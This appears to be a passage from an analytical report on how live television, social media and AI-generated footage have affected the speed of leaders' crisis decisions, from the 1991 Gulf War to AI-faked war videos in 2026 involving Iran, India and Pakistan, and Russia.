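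How far a reply commits a leader depends on its wording. "We are looking into it" commits a leader to nothing, although it invites the stories that Cutler and Rubin described. The claim that a hasty televised reply can trap a leader in a bad policy is plausible but unproven, since Gilboa gives no example of it. Gilboa does suggest making waiting look better by letting cameras film senior officials entering and leaving the president's offices, so that viewers can see deliberation going on.

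Live coverage also pushes aside diplomats and experts, whose reports arrive later and have less impact than pictures. During the 1991 coup attempt in Moscow, Boris Yeltsin's telephone messages did not impress Bush enough until television showed Yeltsin resisting. The pictures were genuine and gave Bush a more accurate idea of events, but a forger could exploit the same trust in pictures over reports.

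Adversaries can use live broadcasts to upset a government's plans, as Iraq did twice in the 1990s. Coverage also raises expectations of quick success. Early in the 1991 Gulf War, CNN's reports from the Pentagon made it seem to Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that only the victory parade was left to organise. Reporters judge policies almost as soon as officials announce them. In 1994, minutes after American negotiators announced an accord to end military rule in Haiti, a reporter rang the White House about a story on whether it was good diplomacy or doomed to fail.

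Gilboa's remaining constraint, deficient reporting, is the closest to the problem of synthetic footage. By the early 1990s the networks were using foreign videotape whose origins they did not know. Tom Wolzien of NBC worried that by the time a tape went on the air "nobody has the foggiest idea who made it", or whether the pictures were staged. According to the journalist Marvin Kalb, the networks were also giving camcorders to political activists around the world. But an editor still had to choose to air such a tape, whereas anyone can post a clip on social media.

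### February 1991: half an hour to answer

In February 1991, as the American-led coalition was about to begin its ground assault on Iraqi forces, Saddam Hussein made a statement meant to suggest that he would accept the coalition's terms for ending the war. Television anchors around the world were soon saying that the war might be over. Allied leaders jammed the White House switchboard with calls asking what the United States would do. Bush thought the peace plan was false, but he feared Saddam might use it to escape defeat. He and Baker felt they had less than thirty minutes to dismiss the offer or risk the break-up of the coalition.

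Bush told his officials they had to get on the air fast. He wanted to inform all 26 members of the coalition, and Fitzwater suggested CNN as the quickest way, because every country had it and was watching. Gilboa judges that Bush understood the manoeuvre and neutralised it.

The thirty-minute deadline was Bush and Baker's estimate of how long their allies would wait, and nobody knows whether the coalition would have cracked if they had missed it. Haass explained to Livingston how officials set such deadlines during the war. If Saddam spoke at four or five in the afternoon, Washington time, they had to reply by half past four or five. Otherwise his version would lead the evening news, and people in the Middle East, seven or eight hours ahead, would go to bed believing that he had made a great new offer.

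Bush was already fighting a war and had a plan for its next stage, so the hurry did not push him into one. The hurry would have been more dangerous if the offer had been sincere, because half an hour is very little time to find that out.

*Effects of Real-Time News Coverage on Foreign Policy* (Seib, 2000) describes a similar case from a few weeks earlier. Shortly before the air war began, CNN's Bernard Shaw reported from Baghdad that an Iraqi official had expressed willingness to discuss all issues. A writer for the Dow Jones news wire overstated this, and American share prices soared. Shaw went straight back on the air to clarify. Bush's officials responded far more cautiously than traders, perhaps because they had little to lose by waiting, while a trader who waited might have missed the rise.

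### November 1998: bombers in the air

In November 1998 Clinton authorised an attack on Iraq for defying United Nations resolutions on weapons inspections. On 14 November American bombers were already in the air when CNN's Brent Sadler broadcast a live statement by an Iraqi official from Baghdad. The official said that Iraq had responded "positively" to an urgent letter from the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, asking it to let the inspectors return, and that it had faxed a commitment to the UN.

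A National Security Council staff member was watching and called Samuel Berger, the national security adviser, who told Clinton. Clinton followed CNN for details while he consulted his senior advisers, then ordered the bombers to abort their mission.

Gilboa counts this as a successful manipulation by Saddam, who went on ignoring the inspection resolutions. The fast news also stopped an attack. If it had arrived a few hours later, the bombs might have fallen on a country that had just promised to comply.

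Clinton lost little by calling off the attack. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days in mid-December, after the promise proved empty. A leader can reasonably accept weaker evidence for calling off an attack than for starting one, because a cancelled attack can be launched later but a bombing can't be undone. An adversary can exploit this. A forged broadcast of an Iraqi official making the same promise might have worked just as well, at least until someone checked with the UN about the fax.

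### How far to trust the testimony

Gilboa worked mainly from memoirs, interviews and other public statements by leaders, officials and journalists. These people took part in the events, and outsiders can rarely observe a decision being made. But officials have a reason to blame television, because a bad decision looks more forgivable if reporters left no time to think. A frantic half-hour is also easier to remember than a week in which everyone ignored the news. Steury had a similar doubt about the history of the telegraph, and thought Nickles had perhaps listened too much to diplomats' "anguished bleating".

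Many of the witnesses, including Fitzwater, Myers, Rubin, Tutwiler and Burns, were press officers, so they faced news deadlines whether or not the president had anything to decide. Myers's thirty-minute figure was a guess about how a past crisis would have gone under another president, rather than a recollection of one she had worked on.

Some of the same officials denied that television had changed what they did. In March 1991 Iraqi forces crushed Shiite and Kurdish rebellions while gruesome pictures came out of northern Iraq. Baker confirmed to Livingston that American policy was to stay out regardless of what the pictures showed. Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, said officials were "quite cynical" about the media's impact, because media attention was too fickle to matter. These denials need discounting too, since few officials would admit that a news channel had changed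 their minds. Still, both kinds of testimony can be true, since television may have hurried officials' public statements without changing policy.

Records from the time are less open to hindsight. After Chinese troops attacked demonstrators around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, Bush wrote in his diary that the networks were pushing him to almost break relations with China, which he did not want. He wrote to the Chinese leader, Deng Xiaoping, that he had resisted the clamour for stronger action. Seib concludes from cases like this that coverage affects weak policies more than well-considered ones. That is probably right, but it is hard to test because people tend to call a policy firm after it has survived.

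Almost all of this evidence concerns fast statements, which are very different from fast uses of force. In the cases Gilboa recounts in detail, the only military order that a live broadcast prompted was Clinton's order to turn back. On 11 September 2001, people around the world watched the World Trade Center collapse on live television, but George W. Bush took the time he needed to prepare a response, and American strikes on Afghanistan began nearly four weeks later. Gilboa acknowledges this, and thinks the media applied less pressure because terrorists had struck the United States itself and the public expected reporters to be patriotic.

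Gilboa argues that the pressure does the most harm when the right response isn't obvious, when advisers disagree and when the president needs time to consult them. A video of an attack that the staff can neither confirm nor rule out could easily create all three conditions.

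## What systematic studies of television and social media found

Officials who said that live television had hurried them were describing their own decisions from memory. Scholars can check some of these claims against dated records, such as broadcast logs, newspaper archives and hourly social media activity. Most scholars have studied whether coverage changed what governments did, and far fewer have studied how quickly governments acted, which matters more for decision time.

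### Somalia and the order of events

In December 1992 American marines landed in Somalia, where people were starving during a civil war, to protect food deliveries. Many commentators and some officials believed that television pictures had led the United States to send them. "The media got us into Somalia and then got us out," wrote John Shattuck, an assistant secretary of state under Clinton, whom Gilboa quotes in *Global Communication and Foreign Policy*.

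Steven Livingston and Todd Eachus tested the first half of that sentence in 1995 by plotting news coverage and official decisions on one timeline. They counted the stories about Somalia on the American broadcast networks and on CNN from July to December 1992, and Livingston reprinted the charts in his 1997 paper. CNN had hardly mentioned Somalia before the United States announced an airlift of emergency food in August. Coverage on the broadcast networks also followed the government's decisions. It increased fivefold almost overnight after the White House announced the relief effort on 14 August, and grew again after Bush approved sending 28,000 troops in late November.

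Some officials had been trying to interest the White House for months. The US Agency for International Development had helped ship about 12,000 tons of food to Somalia in 1991, long before most journalists noticed the famine. Its disaster relief office, with allies in Congress and the State Department, then used the press to get the attention of senior White House officials. *Working Case Study* (2020), from the Washington think tank CNAS, likewise credits a few members of Congress with drawing journalists and the White House to the crisis, though it doesn't describe them as decisive on their own.

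Comparing dates is a good way to rule out causes, because a wave of stories that began after the president's decision can't have caused it. But a president may act because he expects bad coverage, and counting stories can't detect that influence or the effect of a single article he happened to read.

Robinson (1999), in *The CNN effect*, raised a different objection. Livingston and Eachus had concluded that there was no CNN effect because officials set the news agenda, but they assumed that the coverage influenced Bush. Robinson pointed out that Bush might have had other reasons to intervene. He also asked why coverage of Liberia's war in the 1990s had not led to intervention there, which a theory about who controls the news can't explain.

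Livingston's later figures suggest that journalists pay attention to a war largely because their own government does. He counted mentions of the 13 worst humanitarian emergencies in five American news organisations from January 1995 to mid-May 1996. Bosnia had 13% of the people at risk but received between 44% and 67% of the mentions, depending on the organisation. CNN mentioned Ethiopia, where three to four million people were at risk, three times. Livingston concluded that official action and the presence of American troops typically trigger coverage. This may no longer hold for footage that anyone can post, because millions of people can now see a war before officials take an interest in it.

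### Robinson's model: uncertain policy and critical coverage

Robinson proposed that coverage changes policy only when two conditions hold. The government must be uncertain about its policy, either because it has none or because its members disagree. The coverage must also be extensive, with several days of front-page stories and television headlines, and it must be sympathetic to the victims and critical of the government for doing nothing. A government that has made up its mind can use briefings and announcements to shape the news, and can wait out any remaining criticism.

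In *The News Media and Intervention*, Robinson (2000) tested the model on three American decisions. The table gives his results. The article counts cover the New York Times and the Washington Post, and the broadcast figures are for the CBS evening news.

| Case | Coverage | Policy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somalia, three weeks before 25 November 1992 | 0.8 articles a day; 3.5 minutes on CBS in total | Troop decision still to come | Bush decides to send troops |
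| Somalia, 25 November to 9 December 1992 | 9 articles a day; 132 minutes on CBS in total | Settled | Marines land |
| Bosnia, July 1995 | 8 articles a day; top story on CBS for four days | Uncertain | Threat of air strikes on 23 July |
| Kosovo, 1 April to 26 May 1999 | More than 17 articles a day; on CBS almost every day | Settled against ground troops | No ground troops |

Somalia was supposed to be the easy case for the CNN effect, but the evidence did not support it. CBS averaged ten seconds a night on Somalia in the weeks before Bush's decision and about nine minutes a night in the two weeks after it. Most of the later stories supported the operation, and Bush could use them to build support at home.

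In Bosnia, Serb forces captured Srebrenica, a United Nations "safe area", on 11 July 1995. Journalists condemned Western governments for failing to protect the town, with phrases such as "one humiliation after another". The Clinton administration was debating whether to use force if the Serbs attacked Gorazde, another safe area, and on 23 July it threatened air strikes. Robinson had expected this to be a hard case for his model, because the usual explanation was that the United States acted to prevent the collapse of the UN mission. He concluded that coverage was probably a key factor in the decision, partly because memoirs and other accounts also mentioned it.

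NATO was already bombing Serbia when Serb forces sped up the expulsion of ethnic Albanians from Kosovo. Newspapers covered the refugees about twice as heavily as they had covered Srebrenica, and in April they criticised relying on bombing alone. Clinton still refused to send ground troops, and did not authorise the attack helicopters that NATO's commander wanted. Robinson inferred that a settled policy matters more than the tone of the news.

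Three cases can illustrate the model but can't establish it. The Bosnian case, on which the claim of influence rests, is also hard to interpret. The fall of Srebrenica produced the headlines, but it gave the administration good reason to rethink its policy even without them. Any event large enough to dominate the news for a week will also tend to unsettle a government. Gilboa notes that Western governments had earlier stayed out of Bosnia, in 1991 and 1992, despite many reports of atrocities.

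Governments may also respond to coverage with gestures. *Media as a Driving Force in International Politics* (Robinson, 2013) describes interviews from the early 1990s in which the journalist Nik Gowing asked officials how they dealt with television pressure. They seldom changed strategy. More often they made tactical or cosmetic decisions, such as flying a few injured children out of a war zone, to deflect demands for larger action. Robinson concluded that coverage has the least influence over the use of force and more over aid, where leaders risk less. A leader who sends troops in response to coverage has to worry about later pictures of dead soldiers.

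If Robinson's model is right, synthetic footage should have most effect on a government whose advisers are divided. A government that had already decided to investigate any reported attack before responding would be harder to influence. Robinson studied pressure through public opinion, however, not whether officials believe false information about the event itself. A firm policy of retaliation could make a government quicker to act on a false report.

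### Why the debate stayed unresolved

After a decade of research, Gilboa (2005) concluded in *Global television news and foreign policy* that the arguments among officials, journalists and scholars had not resolved the issue. Their contradictory statements left people more confused.

Gilboa argued in 2002 that people define the CNN effect broadly in discussion, as a loss of control to television, but scholars have to define it narrowly to test it, and a narrow version is easier to disprove. The government's aims also matter, because one that wants to intervene may encourage reporting of atrocities, while a reluctant one has to resist the same reporting. Heavy coverage before an intervention could therefore have helped cause the decision or been part of a campaign to sell it.

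The creation of safe havens for Kurds in northern Iraq in 1991 shows how hard these explanations are to separate. The sociologist Martin Shaw analysed news bulletins and found that they grew more critical of Western leaders until those leaders proposed the havens. Robinson objected that Shaw had said little about the leaders' other motives. One was that Turkey, an American ally fighting its own Kurdish insurgency, did not want the refugees to stay on its border. Bush's adviser Scowcroft told Livingston about this concern and said he didn't know what the United States would have done "with just television pictures". An analysis of news bulletins can't separate the influence of the coverage from that of Turkey, because both pushed leaders towards the same action.

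Interviews also have problems. Robinson complained that the journalist Warren Strobel, who had interviewed many officials, wrote both that the media could strongly influence policy and that they did not cause intervention. Officials contradict themselves too. Baker wrote in his memoirs that the Tiananmen killings had shown the power of global communications "to drive policy", yet he told Livingston that pictures had not changed American policy on the Iraqi rebellions.

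### Hurrying a decision without changing it

The records contradict officials on one point, since the dates don't fit Shattuck's claim that the media got the United States into Somalia. Neither timeline tests his claim that the media also got it out. The studies are compatible with officials' testimony about speed, because the studies recorded what governments decided, not how long they deliberated.

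Suppose Clinton would have threatened air strikes over Gorazde anyway, but the headlines led him to do it a week earlier. Officials would be right to say that television had hurried them, and a scholar who recorded only whether Clinton made the threat would correctly find that coverage had not changed the policy. Gilboa's constraints also hurry officials without determining what they decide.

To measure how early coverage affects the speed of decisions, researchers would need to know when officials first heard of an event, met to discuss it and made a decision, for similar events with and without such coverage. Governments keep these records secret for years, if they make them at all. Even complete minutes might not reveal a leader's private reasons.

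These cases probably also tell us little about crises. Somalis, Bosnians and Kosovars were in danger, but the United States was not, so its leaders could take days or weeks to decide. Twelve days passed between the fall of Srebrenica and the threat over Gorazde. A leader who sees footage of a burning warship may have only hours, and will be worried about further attacks as well as news coverage.

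### The 2012 Gaza conflict, hour by hour

Zeitzoff (2018), in *Does Social Media Influence Conflict?*, studied a faster conflict with much finer data. In November 2012, Israel fought Hamas, the armed Palestinian movement that ruled Gaza, for 179 hours. For each hour, Zeitzoff recorded both sides' military actions, the behaviour of outside governments and the United Nations, and the support people abroad expressed for each side on social media. He used liveblogs (news reports that journalists update as events happen) and hundreds of thousands of tweets, according to American University's *New Research Reveals Influence of Social Media on Modern Warfare*.

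His method, a Bayesian structural vector autoregression, estimates how each of these series responds to earlier changes in all of them. If Israel strikes less heavily at 3 p.m., for example, the model estimates how much of the change followed from Hamas's rocket fire, diplomatic activity or online support in the preceding hours. "Structural" means that the researcher also makes assumptions about which series can affect which within the same hour. "Bayesian" means that the estimates start from prior expectations, which helps keep them stable with only 179 observations.

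Zeitzoff found that shifts in online support reduced the intensity of the fighting, especially on Israel's side. The effect was larger than that of the United States, Egypt or the United Nations. These findings go against the worry that a fast public reaction pushes armed forces to escalate, at least when the public is abroad.

Sides (2011), in *Using Social Media to Measure Conflict in the Gaza Strip*, summarises an earlier study in which Zeitzoff also coded the fighting of 2008 and 2009 by the hour. After Israeli ground troops entered Gaza, each side responded about twice as strongly to the other's provocations. After the UN Security Council voted on the conflict, Israel's response fell by half, while Hamas's rose slightly. The vote coincided with a marked change in that war, so it would be unwise to conclude from the 2012 result that online opinion generally matters more than diplomacy.

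Hourly data give a much better idea of what came first than the daily counts Livingston and Eachus used, but they can't rule out a shared cause. Rumours of a ceasefire, for instance, might both change what people post and lead commanders to hold back. Zeitzoff also drew his data on the fighting from social media, so a change in what people posted about might have affected both measures. It is unclear from the model whether Israeli leaders were watching Twitter or worrying about the foreign governments whose citizens were using it.

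The Israeli military announced the operation in a tweet, and Hamas's armed wing replied with tweets of its own. *Gaza Conflict and Role of Social Media* (2012), a commentary from the Singapore institute RSIS, judged that these exchanges had far less influence than enthusiasts thought. Zeitzoff's study is stronger evidence because it tested for an effect, though it covers only one conflict.

Posts can also draw an outside power further into a war. *Manifesto in 140 Characters or Fewer*, a study of the 2011 Libyan civil war, found that the rebels' tweets increased cooperation with them when the tweets explained what sort of regime they wanted or stressed the government's atrocities. The Libyan and Gazan results are compatible if pictures of suffering restrain the side that appears to have caused it and encourage others to help the victims. In that case, faked footage of a massacre might have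 both effects if foreign audiences believed it.

### Leaders' messages in a crisis

Some of the most closely read posts come from leaders. In *Escalation by Tweet*, Williams and Drew (2020) examined how governments used Twitter in crises between mid-2018 and early 2020, some involving nuclear-armed states. They thought the platform differed from older diplomatic channels because it was fast, informal and open to everyone. An official could post a message without the review by several departments that a formal statement would normally receive.

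Their main example began on 31 December 2019, when a crowd attacked the American embassy in Baghdad. The United States then killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in a drone strike, and Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. By 9 January, Trump and his secretaries of state and defence had posted 136 tweets about the crisis, half of them Trump's, while three senior Iranian figures had posted 35.

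The American messages conflicted. On 4 January Trump threatened to hit 52 Iranian sites, including some important to Iranian culture. On 3 and 4 January the secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, posted 23 tweets about his calls to world leaders, stressing that the United States wanted peace in the region. Williams and Drew ask which of these messages an Iranian official should have believed. The two countries had no embassies in each other's capitals, so it was hard to ask for clarification.

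A tweet can also reach the wrong audience, a problem that Williams and Drew call "collateral messaging". In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, Trump tweeted that the United States had been "cocked & loaded to retaliate". Voters at home may have seen this as resolve, but Iranian officials responded angrily. In the same tweet, Trump said he had called off the strike ten minutes before it was due, after a general told him, in answer to his question, that 150 people would die. By this account, the tweet only reported a decision he had already made.

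Williams and Drew conclude that tweets are unlikely to start a crisis by themselves but can accelerate one already under way. They advise officials to stop posting during crises except to share agreed government statements. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for acceleration is fairly thin. Counting tweets shows how much leaders said and how badly their messages clashed, but not how the other side understood those messages or whether it would have acted more slowly without them. Crises between nuclear-armed states are also rare, and none has ended in nuclear war, so researchers have no case of the worst outcome to compare with the others.

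### December 2016: Pakistan answers a fabricated threat

Two episodes that predate current AI video tools provide a baseline for judging what AI adds. The first began on 20 December 2016, when a website called AWD News published a few lines of invented text claiming that Israel's defence minister had threatened to destroy Pakistan in a nuclear attack if it sent troops to Syria, according to Scroll.in's *Fake news story about Israel threatening Pakistan with nuclear attack irks Islamabad*.

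Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, replied on Twitter that "Israel forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too". NTI's *Fake News, Real Consequences* dates his reply to 23 December. Israel's defence ministry answered on Twitter the next day that nobody had made the threat and the story was entirely false.

A careful reader could have caught the forgery quickly. Dawn's *Khawaja Asif reacts to fake news, Israeli defence ministry clarifies position* (2016) points out that the fake article's headline quoted the Israeli defence minister, while its first paragraph attributed the words to a former one, Moshe Ya'alon, who had left office in May. The Times of Israel's *Pakistani officials chide defense minister for Israel nuclear threat* adds that Israel had never publicly threatened to use nuclear weapons, so the claim was very unlikely even before anyone looked at the article. Asif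 seems to have ignored this base rate.

The minister had time to check the story, which had been online for three days, and no deadline forced him to respond. A senior official in Pakistan's foreign ministry blamed social media for letting people react without thinking, but complained too that the minister appeared not to have consulted anyone. One call to the ministry might have prevented the mistake. Twitter helped correct the mistake as well as spread it, since the Israeli ministry could reply publicly within a day to a government with which Israel had no diplomatic relations.

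The exchange did not become a crisis, which fits Williams and Drew's view that a post alone is unlikely to start one. Pakistan and Israel were not in a confrontation, and neither expected the other to attack. The same tweet would have been more alarming from an Indian or Pakistani minister while the two countries' armies were exchanging fire.

### The Pulwama-Balakot crisis of 2019

India and Pakistan had such a confrontation two years later. On 14 February 2019 a suicide bomber from the Pakistan-based militant group Jaish-e-Mohammed killed 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama in Kashmir. On 26 February Indian aircraft bombed what India described as the group's training camp near the Pakistani town of Balakot. The next day Pakistan shot down an Indian fighter, captured the pilot and soon returned him.

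Misleading images appeared almost immediately after the Pulwama bombing, and most of them required no special tools. *Fake News Floods Social Media In The Aftermath Of Pulwama* (Chowdhury, 2019) reported that by 16 February people were widely sharing an old video of an explosion in Iraq as footage of the attack. BuzzFeed News' *India And Pakistan May Be On The Brink Of War* reported that doctored pictures placing the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi beside the bomber had gone viral within a day of the bombing.

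More misinformation followed the air strike. Alt News' *February round up misinformation industry feeds off Pulwama attack and Indo-Pak tension* traced one photograph that supposedly showed the damage back to the October 2005 earthquake. The photograph did show Balakot, so a viewer who checked only the location would have accepted it. Center for Media Engagement's *Fake News and Real Tensions* describes the Indian and Pakistani governments, news organisations and ordinary users spreading false material, including inflated body counts and mislabelled photographs from earlier conflicts. War Room, the online journal of the US Army War College, says that Pakistan circulated old pictures of downed jets as if they came from the recent air battle. The Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty* treats this episode as a precedent for the false claims that spread during the four days of fighting between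 the two countries in 2025.

It is much less clear whether any of it affected the governments' decisions. In an opinion piece for the European Leadership Network, Mishra argues that social media escalated the crisis because leaders on both sides used it to rally support and felt compelled to manage public expectations. That may be right, but she gives no example of a decision that a post changed. The Pulwama bombing killed 40 Indian police, and the Indian government knew that without a video. The false footage exaggerated or misattributed real events and fed anger that already had a cause.

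Misleading clips were circulating within two days, but India waited 12 days to strike, which also makes it less likely that footage forced a hasty attack. False images may still have added to public anger, and that anger may have made a strike more likely. The timing can't show whether the images affected the decision, because India might have retaliated on the same day without them.

Events moved faster after the air strike, and Pakistan responded within about a day, but false claims may also have made it easier for both sides to stop at this stage. India announced that its bombs had killed a large number of militants, and Pakistan said they had done little damage. People in each country had pictures, many of them old, that seemed to support their own government's version. If both publics believed their side had come out ahead, their leaders had less to lose by going no further.

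## Recorded cases of synthetic footage in conflicts, 2022 to 2026

The false pictures that followed the Balakot air strike were mostly old photographs with new captions. Since 2022, AI-generated footage has also circulated among people fighting or watching wars. It is usually possible to find out what such a clip showed and when it was exposed as fake, but much harder to find out what a leader did because of it. In most cases, leaders seem to have done nothing in response.

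### Before 2026

On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers placed a video on the website of a Ukrainian television channel in which President Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms. The head fitted the body badly and the voice sounded wrong. Ukrainian officials had warned two weeks earlier that Russia might release such a video. Zelensky responded to the fake the day it appeared with a recording of his own. No reports emerged of units surrendering because of it, though a few soldiers may have believed it for an hour or two.

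On 22 May 2023 an apparently AI-generated image of black smoke beside the Pentagon spread on Twitter, helped by accounts with paid verification badges. American share prices fell by about 0.3% and recovered within minutes. The local fire department said that morning that there had been no explosion. Some traders had evidently sold before checking, but the American government had no decision to make, because the officials who would have had to respond were in the Pentagon themselves.

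On 10 May 2025, India struck Pakistan's Nur Khan airbase during fighting between the two nuclear-armed states. In the following hours, people shared AI-made satellite images, deepfake videos of damaged airfields and a fake recording of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert, according to Modern Diplomacy's *How AI-Powered Disinformation Could Ignite a Nuclear Crisis in South Asia*. A deepfake of Pakistan's prime minister conceding defeat also went viral during the fighting, and Indian television channels aired old or AI-generated clips as battlefield footage.

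The recording of the nuclear alert could have done the most harm, since an Indian commander who believed it might have expected a nuclear attack. But India and Pakistan stopped fighting that same day, after senior officers spoke over their military hotline. The Modern Diplomacy article, an opinion piece, argues that the fakes made the crisis worse, but it names no decision they changed. It also cites the Zelensky video as evidence that synthetic media can upend national policy, though that video did not do so. Nobody outside the two governments knows whether either high command heard the recording, or how long they took to dismiss it.

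In June 2025, Israel and Iran fought for twelve days. PolitiFact (2025) quoted Emmanuelle Saliba of the digital forensics company Get Real Labs, who called it the first conflict in which she had seen generative AI used at scale. Accounts on both sides shared AI images. By the time the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, the public and fact-checkers had some experience with AI-generated images of war.

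### The burning carrier, March 2026

Trump's telephone call about the Abraham Lincoln is the only case here in which a head of government has described checking a clip himself, though the clip may not have been AI-generated.

People shared at least three different pieces of footage as proof that Iran had hit the USS Abraham Lincoln, and only one of them appears to be AI-generated. Tuquero (2026) pointed out in *Videos do not show missile strike on USS Abraham Lincoln* that the planes on the water in that clip had unrealistic shapes. Duke traced the second clip to a post of 23 June 2025 that made a similar claim during the previous war with Iran, and thought it came from the military video game Arma 3. The third showed a real American warship on fire, which Alphonso (2026) identified in *2020 US Navy Ship Fire Shared As Iranian Attack On USS Lincoln* as the Bonhomme Richard, an amphibious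 assault ship that burned in July 2020.

Careful readers could have found reason to doubt the video in its captions. One post said the Lincoln was sinking in the Persian Gulf and an Arabic caption said it was under attack in the Red Sea, while news reports placed it in the Arabian Sea. Lead Stories' *Video does not prove Iranian missile struck or sunk USS Abraham Lincoln* (2026) dates the version with the Arabic caption to 28 February, the first day of the war. US Central Command denied the next day that Iran had hit the ship, but the story kept spreading, and by midday on 2 March one post claiming that the carrier had sunk had 8 million views.

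Trump first complained publicly about the footage on 15 March and described the call the next day. The White House transcript does not give the date of the call. Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, is the only general on the transcript's list of people Trump referred to, so Trump probably called him. Trump did not say where he had seen the clip, but a reporter in Coast FM's *Trump fooled by fake AI video* presumed it was on social media.

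The missing date of Trump's call matters for judging how quickly he was informed. If he called on the first day, he got his answer about as fast as anyone outside the navy could have. But on 14 March, as Yeni Şafak's *Trump claims Iran used AI to fake footage of US carrier* (2026) recounts, a spokesman for Iran's armed forces claimed that Iran had "neutralized" the carrier. If that claim prompted the call, Central Command's denial had been public for two weeks, and the president had still given more weight to a clip than to his own military's announcement.

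Trump called the episode "my first glimpse of AI", but nobody has established which clip he saw. It could have been the video game footage or the footage of the 2020 fire. He may also have misremembered the call. He quoted the general as saying that nobody had fired a bullet at the ship, but Central Command had said that Iran fired missiles and missed by a long way.

Trump described no military decision that depended on whether the carrier had been hit. American forces had struck more than 7,000 targets in Iran by 16 March, so a hit would have added a grievance to a war already in progress. A president at peace would have faced a much more dangerous choice. The clip did add to Trump's anger at the press. He wrote that publications that spread the story should face treason charges, although The Express Tribune's *Trump accuses Iran of using AI to spread disinformation* (2026) found that few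 Western outlets had picked it up.

### Kharg Island, 30 and 31 August 2026

Five months later Trump published a fake of his own. On 30 August American forces struck two launchers on Larak, an Iranian island in the Strait of Hormuz, where a US official said Iranian forces were preparing to fire rockets carrying sea mines. Iran responded by firing missiles at two American air bases in Jordan. These were the first direct attacks in a month.

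Hours later, on Sunday night in Washington, Trump wrote on Truth Social, "Kharg Island being blown to smithereens!!!" Kharg, about 660 km west of Larak, handled 90% of Iran's oil exports before the war. The Washington Examiner's *Trump posts video of 'Kharg Island being blown to smithereens'* describes the accompanying video as a view past the back of a pilot's head, with bombs exploding across an industrial site below. A second clip showed explosions engulfing the terminal. Both clips were AI-generated, and nobody had attacked Kharg.

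*Trump posts AI video of Iran's Kharg in 'smithereens'* (Stewart and Lawder, 2026), a Reuters report, said it was unclear whether the president was threatening an attack or announcing one. The White House and the Defense Department did not reply immediately because it was outside business hours. Reuters ran the clip through detection software, which indicated that it was most likely synthetic, and noted that several hours had passed without any evidence of an attack. On Monday, Vice President JD Vance explained the post to reporters, saying that the president liked to vary his style online and had wanted to make a point (Associated Press, *Vance says Trump likes to 'switch it up'*, 2026).

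Iran hardly needed Vance's explanation because it could check with its own terminal. The head of its state oil company called Trump's posts "laughable", according to Common Dreams' *'The President of the United States Is Mentally Unwell'* (2026).

The announcement could have been true, though. American forces had bombed Kharg in March, sparing the oil pipes, which Trump said at the time they could destroy on "5 minutes' notice". But he had also made several AI posts about Kharg since the war began, according to The Nightly's *Donald Trump shares AI video of Kharg Island being bombed* (2026), so such a video was likely to appear whether or not an attack was under way. It was therefore weak evidence of an attack, and Iranian officials had good reason to treat it that way.

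A mistake could still have been dangerous. Iran had said that it would answer any strike on its major oil and gas facilities with devastating attacks on its Gulf neighbours. An Iranian missile crew that had lost contact with headquarters, or a Gulf government deciding whether to raise its alert, would have found the post harder to dismiss than the manager of the terminal did. No report suggests that anyone in that position acted on it. The closest to a possible exception is a drone attack that Iran's army said it made on Al Minhad air base in the United Arab Emirates early on Monday. Sunday night in Washington is Monday morning in the Gulf, so the attack and the post may have come close together. But the army said it attacked because of the casualties on Larak, which is enough to explain the attack.

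Oil prices are no better as evidence of the post's effect. Brent crude, the international benchmark, stood at $91 a barrel on Monday morning, up nearly 5% from a low of $87 in the previous 24 hours, according to Edwards (2026), in *Trump threatens to blow Kharg Island 'to smithereens'*. In the same period the US and Iran had exchanged real fire, and Iran's Revolutionary Guards had claimed that mines had set a supertanker ablaze in the strait, which the US military later denied. Trump had also announced an oil deal with Venezuela, which should have pushed prices down. Only minute-by-minute prices around the post could separate its effect from the rest, and even those might mislead if other news arrived at the same moment.

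A head of state posted the video during an exchange of fire, on the account he uses for genuine announcements. Beyond what Vance said, it is not known whether he meant it as a threat, a taunt or a joke. *Trump vows to hit Iran hard after first exchanges of fire* (Hafezi and Lawder, 2026) quoted a senior Iranian source who called the night's fighting "limited and contained". The Iranian leadership does not seem to have taken the video for the start of something larger.

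### Russian units and the towns they had not captured

In Ukraine, the Russian army's synthetic footage may have misled people including its own commanders. In September, the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group that maps the front, published *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (Bern, 2026). The report described Russian sources increasingly relying on AI-generated and AI-altered videos to claim ground Russia did not hold.

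The usual method is to add soldiers or a flag to footage of a real place. In July a Russian military blogger posted a clip of a soldier with a Russian flag outside Bilyi Kolodiaz, a village in the Kharkiv region. The soldier was too large for the scene and then vanished. A week later Russia's defence ministry announced the capture of the village, while the Ukrainian General Staff said that Russian troops were still 10 km away.

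In October, Russian field commanders told President Vladimir Putin that they had taken Dobropillia, a town in the Donetsk region, and he announced its capture publicly. Kyrylo Budanov, the head of Zelensky's office, denied it on 20 October. The Russian defence ministry circulated footage of a soldier waving a flag from the window of a ruined building. Ruslan Leviev, head of the investigative group Conflict Intelligence Team, noticed that the flag suddenly changed position, as if its opposite edge were now attached to the pole. Ukrainian troops still held the town nearly three weeks after Putin's announcement.

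These details come from a Financial Times investigation, which The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026) summarised on 9 November. ISW had by then identified 35 such videos. Daniel Mealie of ISW thought that individual combat units were making them on their own initiative, under pressure to show results, although the defence ministry reposted several. Such videos kept appearing after the investigation. On 15 November a Russian blogger posted a clip of a supposed artillery strike in the town of Druzhkivka, crediting the 3rd Army Corps. *Russian forces keep faking sweeping advances with AI* (Katola, 2026) reports that ISW cited the clip as AI-doctored and had previously linked that corps to suspected fakes.

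One of the newspaper's sources described how false claims of captured settlements become orders, and said Stalin shot people for making such claims. An officer boasts to a colonel that he has taken a settlement, the colonel tells a general, and the claim passes up through the General Staff to the commander-in-chief. The troops then receive orders to hold the settlement and take the next one, though they may no longer be anywhere near the first.

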